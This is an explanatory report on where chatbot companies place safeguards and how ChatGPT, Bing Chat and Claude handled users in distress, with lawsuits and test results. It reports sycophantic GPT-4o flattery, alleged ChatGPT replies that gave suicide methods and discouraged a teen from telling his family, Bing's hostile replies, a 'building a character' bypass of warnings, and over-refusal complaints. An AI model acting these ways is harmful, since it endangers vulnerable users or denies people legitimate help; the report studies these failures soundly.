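# Safeguards that chatbot companies add after reports of harm, and how risk management differs between applications

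## Models, applications and the places where a safeguard can sit

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Bing Chat reply fluently on almost any subject. Since 2023, journalists, families and public authorities have described cases in which a chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, sexualised a child, or helped someone who was planning violence. Some of these cases are still only allegations in court. The companies have usually responded by adding safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a chatbot. A safeguard can sit in the model, in the product around the model, or in the company's procedures. Its position largely determines who can change it, how quickly, and which users it protects.

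### From a general-purpose model to a user

A chatbot starts as a general-purpose model, which is a language model with many possible uses that its maker did not choose in advance. The company that trains the model is the model provider. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. It takes a model that has learned the patterns of language and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or existing models. The model then answers many prompts, a scoring system rates each answer, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

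The provider may run its own chatbot on the finished model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. One company then controls everything from training to the user interface. Or the provider may rent the model out through an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests and gets replies. A company that makes a product this way, such as a talking toy or a support chatbot, is an application builder, and its product is a downstream application. The deployer is the organisation that offers the application to its own users. Builder and deployer are often the same company, but a bank that buys a ready-made support chatbot is only the deployer. Many providers, including OpenAI, both run their own chatbots and rent out their models.

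Microsoft built a lot around OpenAI's GPT-4 to make Bing Chat, which launched in February 2023. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), Bing sent the model each user message along with the recent conversation, standing instructions from Microsoft and the text of the top search results. Microsoft also tested the model on its own, working with OpenAI from late summer 2022 to provoke harmful answers, and later had a separate team attack the Bing application in the form users would see.

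When a provider publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes, anyone can download the model and run or modify it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that the provider has no oversight of what happens next. The provider can correct its own copy but not the copies others have downloaded.

### The layers

Eight places for a safeguard come up again and again in the cases from 2023 onwards. The speeds below are rough.

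| Safeguard | Who can change it | How fast | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The provider | Weeks or months for a new version, about a day to restore an old one | Every application that uses that version |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the application | Hours | That application |
| Classifiers | Provider or builder | Slow to build, quick to adjust | The traffic they scan |
| Routing to another model | Whoever runs the application | Quick, if a suitable model exists | Conversations that trigger it |
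| Product features | Whoever runs the application | Days for a simple limit | That application's users |
| Account enforcement | Provider or builder | At once if automatic, slower with human review | One user, or one builder and all its users |
| Terms for builders | The provider | Quick to write, slow to enforce | Builders, and their users only if builders comply |
| Withdrawal | Provider, builder or deployer | Hours or days for a company's own product, often months for a rented model | Everyone who used it |

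Training is the deepest place to put a safeguard because it changes what the model tends to write in any product. Anthropic, for instance, rewards its Claude models in training for suitable replies to people who mention suicide. A suitable reply includes a crisis referral, which points the person to a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. A builder that rents Claude gets this behaviour automatically, but only as trained into the version it uses. Providers keep older versions available so that builders' products do not change without warning, and a builder that stays on an old version misses later corrections.

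The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It is much quicker to change than the model itself, as an episode at OpenAI in April 2025 showed. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and credits the change with reducing much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours even though that version was ready to use. Producing a better model takes far longer; OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year.

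A company can change a system prompt quickly, but the change affects only the applications that use that prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the instructions in the company's own Claude apps do not apply to the API. A builder that wants similar guidance has to write it. Likewise, any setting in ChatGPT protects ChatGPT's users but not people who talk to the same model through another company's product.

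Classifiers are separate models that label messages, images or accounts. They can check the user's messages, the chatbot's answers before they are sent, or both. Bing's classifiers checked both, and a flag could lead Bing to withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary web search. Anthropic uses a small model to scan conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction. When it finds them, Claude continues to answer, but a banner appears with helplines for the user's country.

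A classifier's label can also decide which model replies. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that in October 2025 ChatGPT was redirecting the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to models OpenAI considered better at handling them. This avoids retraining the model the user picked, but it depends on the classifier detecting the distress.

Product features change the conditions of use without changing the model. Examples include a cap on the length of a chat and parental controls that let a parent set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. These features can be crude, but they are predictable, because a time limit works the same way whatever the model writes.

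Account enforcement acts on people. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be adults. If someone mentions in a conversation that they are younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables it after confirming that the user is a minor. Enforcement is harder through an API, because the provider may not know which of a builder's users sent a request. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if a builder's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the builder's access to the model. A builder can avoid this by attaching a stable code to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI block only the user responsible. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends such codes but does not require them. For now, the blocks on individuals target suspicious requests about biology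 and chemistry, so a builder should not rely on them to detect a user in distress. It can use OpenAI's free classifier for that or make its own.

A provider can also oblige the builder to act. Its usage policy sets out what users and builders may do with the model, and further terms can cover particular groups. For example, OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells builders that serve minors to add suitable filters and monitoring, and reserves a right to audit them. Such terms can apply to products the provider has never seen, but the builder still has to carry them out.

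The bluntest safeguard is to withdraw the chatbot or its model. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within days of launch, after it produced racist abuse in exchanges with users. A model is harder to withdraw when other companies rent it for their products, as with GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep it in their customised chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 17 February as the scheduled shutdown date for one API version, chatgpt-4o-latest. Two dated versions from August and November 2024 remain available to developers until 14 January 2027, eleven months after ChatGPT's users lost the model. OpenAI normally promises developers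 at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three for specialised variants, but it may move faster if safety requires it.

Companies combine these layers because each one fails some of the time. Bengio and colleagues call this approach defence-in-depth. If training fails to prevent a harmful answer, a classifier may still stop it, and monitoring may catch what the classifier misses. The layers work best together when they fail for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attackers got through several layers by designing an attack for each.

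### Bing Chat's limits on conversation length

Microsoft had to choose quickly among these layers in February 2023. Within days of the Bing chatbot's launch, early users and reporters published conversations in which it seemed hostile or infatuated. ITPro Today's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About ‘Feelings’* recounts that it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and told a New York Times columnist that he was unhappily married and in love with it. On 15 February, GeekWire reported, Microsoft explained that the trouble tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions, where the model could become confused or be provoked into a tone that Microsoft had not intended.

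Two days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing asked the user to start a new topic and cleared the conversation. Bing sent the recent conversation back to the model with every new message, so a strange exchange became part of the input for the model's next reply. Clearing the conversation removed that exchange from the input.

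The five-turn limit was a product feature. It was the quickest safeguard to add because Microsoft ran the application and could impose a limit without waiting for a new version of OpenAI's model. The limit required no judgement about content, whereas a new classifier would have needed a definition of a disturbing reply, plus examples and testing. New instructions to the model might have helped, but Microsoft would have had to check that they worked in long conversations, which it understood least.

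The drawback of the cap was that it applied to everyone. Microsoft's figures suggested that it would disrupt few conversations, since most users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. But Microsoft had located the problem at 15 questions and set the limit at five, so it also cut off conversations of six to fourteen questions, where it had reported no particular trouble. Some of those were presumably detailed searches, for which a chat is more useful than a search box.

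Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media, and within the week Microsoft had raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. In its announcement, Microsoft attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" and acknowledged that its internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions. Bing was also ending chats when users asked about its feelings, including those who were only curious. The limits gave Microsoft time but shortened users' conversations. Over the next couple of months, Microsoft raised the cap in steps to 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

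### Missed harm and wrongly blocked use

Any safeguard can miss harm, as when a classifier fails to flag a message from someone in danger. It can also block legitimate use, as when a chatbot refuses to help a researcher who studies suicide prevention. In a statement from the same week as the Bing cap, quoted by Prakash, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was wrongly refusing some requests and wrongly fulfilling others.

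Reducing either missed cases or false flags usually increases the other, and when the harm is rare, false flags can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million conversations involve a user at risk, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will catch 950 and miss 50, but it will also flag 9,990 conversations in which nobody was at risk, more than ten for every correct flag. Making the classifier more sensitive would catch some of the missing 50 but add to the 9,990. The harm done by a false flag depends largely on how the company responds to it. A helpline banner above a harmless conversation is a small nuisance, but a closed account or a call to the police is much more serious.

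Anthropic tested the models it released in late 2025 for both errors. When a single message showed clear risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, and it refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on the same subjects. In conversations of several turns, its score fell to 86%, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 56%. The longer test penalises refusing too much as well as revealing too much, so the remaining 14% is a mixture of the two errors. Anthropic ran these tests without its system prompt, so the results reflect only the training layer. They also suggest that a good score on single messages is a fairly weak guide to performance in the long conversations that Microsoft was unprepared for.

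The same trade-off appeared when Anthropic had its models take over older conversations that might already have become sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic says this is because it trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and toned that down in Opus.

A company can also decide in advance which error it prefers. When OpenAI cannot tell whether a ChatGPT user is an adult, its policy is to apply the under-18 version, accepting that some adults will get restrictions meant for teenagers. In January 2026, three months after setting out that policy, it promised to address complaints about "unnecessary refusals" and replies that users found preachy.

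## ChatGPT and users in distress

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his suicide, which they blame partly on his conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT detects distress, which model replies, how it trains that model, and what ChatGPT carries over between conversations. Nearly all the evidence on whether these changes work comes from OpenAI.

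### How the sycophantic update got through testing

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal in the scoring system that OpenAI uses in training. OpenAI considers these ratings useful for spotting bad answers, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. The company believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

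The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It gave more weight to the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial showed that users liked the model, which is poor evidence against sycophancy because sycophantic answers can also please users.

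Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good. It also acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to steer the model away from flattery through training and system prompts. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that a full solution would require deeper changes to how companies develop and train models.

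### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. He had therefore used earlier versions of GPT-4o, and rolling back the update could not fix whatever went wrong in his conversations. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August.

According to the parents, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began to confide suicidal thoughts to it in November. They allege that it encouraged him to think positively at first, but that from January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods, and that it later helped him draft a suicide note and discouraged him from telling his family. They also blame OpenAI's decisions, alleging that its monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages for self-harm and nobody acted on the flags. They say the company told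 the model to assume that users meant well and, before launching GPT-4o, removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations about suicide.

In November 2025 OpenAI called Adam's death "devastating" but denied responsibility. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. By its count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that he got around the chatbot's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character", and that he broke its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

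The two accounts could both be true, since a chatbot can give a hundred crisis referrals over several months and still give dangerous answers in between. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. It said this happens because parts of the model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. It added that its classifiers had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious it was. These admissions don't prove what happened to Adam, but they make the number of referrals a fairly weak defence on its own, since the parents' complaint is about the other replies.

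### What OpenAI changed

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI announced in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that users in long sessions would see a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break. Users can click to keep chatting. Unlike Microsoft's five-turn cap on Bing, the reminder does not clear the conversation, so the model continues from the same long exchange that may have weakened its safeguards. The reminder probably helps people who have lost track of time more than it helps anyone in a crisis.

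OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published in September, announced parental controls and a plan to switch models when the system detected signs of acute distress. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The router would now send these conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had found that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

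OpenAI's later tests only partly support this choice. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety document published with those models, reports that the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking followed OpenAI's policy 96% to 98% of the time in hard conversations about self-harm, somewhat better than the default chat model. When users showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, it followed the policy only 47% of the time. The chat model scored 25% on the same test in August, but 94% after OpenAI retrained it in October. For those users, switching from the retrained chat model to GPT-5 Thinking would have been worse than staying with it. OpenAI may have taken this into account. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from late October, the company wrote only that it was rerouting conversations from other models to "safer models".

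The retrained chat model went live on 3 October. OpenAI had written detailed guides to several kinds of sensitive conversation, with signs to look for and examples of good and bad replies, and then trained GPT-5, the default model at the time, to follow them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach. In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model's reply acknowledges the fear but states plainly that no aircraft can do this, whereas a sycophantic model might have gone along with the belief. The reply then offers a calming exercise and encourages the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust.

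Some warning signs are hard to recognise from a single message. An ordinary question can mean something different if the user wrote about wanting to die an hour earlier, or in another chat last week. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the model to read each request in the light of earlier ones in the same conversation. For signs spread over several conversations, OpenAI added safety summaries, and a model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then try to calm the exchange, withhold details or suggest something safer. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says they do not serve as a general memory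 of the user.

In tests on hard cases, OpenAI found that safe replies about suicide and self-harm rose by 50% in long single conversations. Across several conversations, they rose by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, by then the default model. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 50% rise could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond cautiously to someone who is in no danger.

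### The October 2025 figures

When OpenAI described the retraining, it also estimated how many users show signs of distress and how much undesired replies had decreased. The estimates covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
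|---|---|---|---|
| Users who show signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, August and October | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

These small percentages represent many people. In its first statement on the sycophantic update, OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since some people in any population this size are suicidal or psychotic. Some users are also counted in more than one column.

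The measurements used different baselines. For live traffic, OpenAI estimated how the new model compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious cases and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The automated tests used more than 1,000 hard conversations in each category. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded these tests, and OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. The test scores are therefore a poor measure of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

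The clinicians' ratings show the smallest improvement, and they are probably the most informative because trained people judged the replies. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, when labelling replies good or bad by coin toss would produce agreement about half the time. Experts evidently differ on what ChatGPT should say to someone in crisis, which limits how precise any such score can be.

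In its live figures, OpenAI also reported how far undesired replies fell but not how common they had been. If 100 in every thousand sensitive replies used to fall short, a 65% fall leaves 35. If one in a thousand did, the same fall leaves about one in three thousand. OpenAI also cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in how it detects them could shift its estimates considerably.

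OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and then measured how often the model did. A better score is good evidence that ChatGPT follows the guides more closely. Finding out whether that helps people would require knowing what happened to users after the conversation.

### Scores on later models

The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, lost a little of the improvement. On the tests in the November 2025 card, it scored 88% on mental health, down from 94% for the October model, and 95% on emotional reliance, down from 99%. OpenAI also measured live replies in a small trial, which suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance, but with wide margins of error.

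By May 2026 OpenAI was using a harder test, in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes and tries to draw out a bad reply. These conversations can go wrong in ways that a fixed script would miss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that kept to its policy:

| Model | Self-harm | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2% | 97.6% | 81.8% |
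| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 96.3% | 99.9% |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant and saw no increase in undesirable replies in live trials. That description is fair, but it omits the larger drop in the self-harm score since GPT-5.2 Instant, some of which may be noise. Nearly 9% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies in the simulated self-harm conversations broke the policy, though ChatGPT has further safeguards around the model that could catch some of them.

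The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, likewise saw no improvement in the related GPT-5.5 model, and pointed out that such tests check only whether a reply violates policy, so a reply can pass even if it is cold or useless to the reader.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers conversations in which no single message reveals the risk. OpenAI reports significant gains in handling these conversations, both with and without safety context from earlier ones. It also warns against comparing scores directly with those in older cards, because its tests and policies keep changing. This makes it hard to say how much safer ChatGPT has become since October 2025. OpenAI uses many of its mental-health tests only internally, so outside researchers who want to check an ordinary adult account have to devise their own.

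### Too late, or too intrusive

Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) welcomed OpenAI's August 2025 promises but doubted they were sincere, citing what it saw as the company's history of putting profit before safety. After the October update, City AM's *ChatGPT* called the improvements "an illusion of care" and argued that vulnerable users remained at risk.

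The charge that OpenAI acted late is hard to dismiss. It did not add psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its standard release tests until October 2025, nearly three years after it launched ChatGPT. It had no such tests when it released the August version of GPT-5, and only learned afterwards that the model scored 27% on mental health. OpenAI replies that since early 2023 it has trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with support. It also says that it was already working on distress before the Raine lawsuit, and that recent cases led it to publish its plans sooner than intended.

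OpenAI responds to the criticism that the changes are unproven by citing its figures and promising to keep measuring. The rise from 27% to 92% is much too large to be chance, so the model's behaviour clearly changed, but the critics are right that nobody has shown a benefit to users.

The opposite complaint is that ChatGPT now treats adults as patients. If someone writes bleakly about a bereavement, ChatGPT may switch them from the model they chose to a different one and give them a helpline number. The Decoder notes that the October update moved away from the warmer, more human manner that OpenAI had once tried to give ChatGPT and that many users had come to like. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms are unavoidable when real cases are this rare.

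OpenAI tries to make each false alarm less harmful. It trains its models to withhold only the unsafe part of an answer, so wrongly flagged users should still get most of what they asked for. In its tests of safety summaries, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This is some evidence that the summaries don't annoy users, but the same kind of evidence, user preference, misled the company in April 2025. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was also less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. When OpenAI announced its plans in August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

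Better training may ease the conflict but is unlikely to end it. OpenAI says that Adam Raine got past ChatGPT's warnings by claiming to be working on a character, a claim that novelists make truthfully. If ChatGPT always accepts the claim, a user in danger can get past the warnings too, but if it questions the claim, it will sometimes refuse a writer. Notes from earlier conversations can help tell the two apart, but ChatGPT would have to store some very private remarks.

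### The states' lawsuits

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published that month by Tech Policy Press, the eight states claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

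*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while seeming agreeable and compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, which generally concern whether a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly, whereas the Raines have to connect ChatGPT to one particular death.

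OpenAI answers that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. It also wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The figures are only a partial answer, because Adam Raine also started with schoolwork, and the weakness that OpenAI identified in August 2025 appears in unusually long conversations, which an average doesn't show. In court, the states can use that admission to argue that OpenAI knew its safeguards might weaken, and OpenAI can reply that it told the public so.

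The eight suits were less than two months old in early December 2026, and they may well end in a settlement. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more private suits on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It filed them in San Francisco County Superior Court, where the Raines had sued. Whether OpenAI is legally responsible for such deaths was still unresolved in November, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) covered the families' cases.

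## ChatGPT's separate experience for teenagers

While families were suing OpenAI, the company built a more restricted version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, and launched the current version, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. The most detailed outside evidence comes from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews digital products for families and tested ChatGPT before and after the launch. In its tests, ChatGPT reliably refused to provide the most dangerous content but often failed to direct a teenager in crisis to professional help and rarely alerted parents, though OpenAI disputes much of this.

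### From parental controls to ChatGPT for Teens

In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls first, then a system to estimate whether each user was an adult. A parent and a teenager link their accounts through an email invitation, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, parents can also switch off voice, image generation, saved memories and the use of the teenager's chats for training. They cannot read the chats, but OpenAI alerts them if it detects signs of acute distress.

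These controls help only if a family sets them up and the teenager accepts them. A teenager can unlink the account, although ChatGPT notifies the parent. Consumer Reports pointed out that a teenager could also open a second account or use ChatGPT without logging in. In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute, another nonprofit, tested ChatGPT with a simulated teenage account and found delays in enforcement and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

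OpenAI then added safeguards that did not depend on parents. In December 2025 it added a section on under-18s to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these rules, explained in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the models should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals and encourage offline relationships and support. They should take extra care over self-harm, sexual roleplay, eating disorders and requests to keep something dangerous secret. In January 2026 OpenAI began to roll out age prediction so that ChatGPT could apply these rules to teenagers who had not given their real age.

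OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presented all this as one product, with some additions, but there is no separate app or model. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media's report on its test, explains that ChatGPT applies different settings and prompts to accounts it believes belong to minors, along with extra classifiers and interface features. A 15-year-old and an adult can talk to the same model, which OpenAI trains to follow stricter rules when the account carries an under-18 label. If a teenager's account is missing that label, the teenager gets the adult version.

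The label turns on a filter for sensitive content that the teenager cannot turn off. The updated Model Spec also rules out romantic language, violent or sexual roleplay in the first person, and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings. Study mode guides students through homework with hints, and parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in that mode. Parents with linked accounts can get alerts about eating disorders as well as self-harm. A month before the launch, OpenAI promised in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) to add more frequent break reminders and to notify parents if it closes a linked account over violent threats. OpenAI also offers teen safety policies to outside developers.

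### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

If a user gives an age between 13 and 17, ChatGPT applies the teenage version automatically. If a user gives an older age, it uses a model to predict their age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. Many of these signals are weak on their own, since a parent or teacher may also ask about algebra homework in the late afternoon.

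OpenAI says that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that, in the meantime, users get some added content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*).

When the model predicts that an adult account belongs to a minor, ChatGPT moves the account to the teenage version. The user can keep using the account, and gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult mistaken for a minor can verify their age in the account settings through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT lifts the restrictions and OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account.

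OpenAI defaults to the under-18 version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of a user's age, but it still has to decide how likely an account must be to belong to a minor before moving it to that version. Suppose 1,000 accounts each have a 30% chance of belonging to a minor. If OpenAI moves only accounts with a chance above 50%, all 1,000 stay on the adult version, including about 300 minors. If it moves every account above 20%, all 1,000 get the teenage version, including about 700 adults. Better signals of age would leave fewer accounts in doubt.

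There is a good argument for erring towards treating adults as teenagers. An adult who loses features will probably notice and can get them back, while a 14-year-old with adult access has little reason to complain. But a lower threshold for classifying users as teenagers also makes more adults choose between a restricted chatbot and showing their face or passport to a company they may never have heard of.

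OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. This is better than OpenAI storing IDs itself, though users still have to trust Persona. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) argued that ID checks are more reliable than asking users to tick a box, but give companies a lot of sensitive information. Its main concern was that smaller chatbot companies might be tempted to use the data for advertising.

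Age prediction also reduces the privacy of adults who are never asked for ID, because OpenAI analyses their habits and conversation topics. Users who don't want this can verify their age with Persona, if that option is available, but they then have to hand over other private information.

Age checks were also meant to give adults more freedom. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults from December. The plan appears not to have gone ahead on that schedule. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for ChatGPT's new default models, described a block intended to stop graphic erotic content from reaching all users, including adults, with tighter limits for those who might be under 18.

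### How Common Sense Media tested it

The Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before the launch and half after. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August 2026 and the second from 25 August to 28 September. The Institute repeated its prompts on matched accounts, some registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others to 17-year-olds without one. In the second round it added free accounts, accounts registered to teenagers of other ages, and some registered to 19-year-olds.

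It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, the worst rating on its scale, and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product until it was safe for them. OpenAI responded that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice.

Common Sense Media advised OpenAI on the 2025 parental controls, and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that it receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses the industry funding and asserts complete editorial independence. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say in the rating. Money from OpenAI would be more likely to soften a rating than harden it, so the funding is a weak reason to distrust this one.

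### Crisis referrals

The Institute wrote 390 mental-health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, which could be a helpline, a specific medical or mental-health professional, or a general medical service. Testers then ran the prompts on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
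|---|---|---|
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Named a helpline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT made 74% of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted, down from 77% before. That difference is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in helplines, about 20 prompts, is harder to dismiss as chance.

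The Institute counted advice to talk to a trusted adult separately, so some of the "missed" replies did include it. A parent may well be the right first contact for a 13-year-old who feels low, but a helpline matters much more for one who is afraid of their parents.

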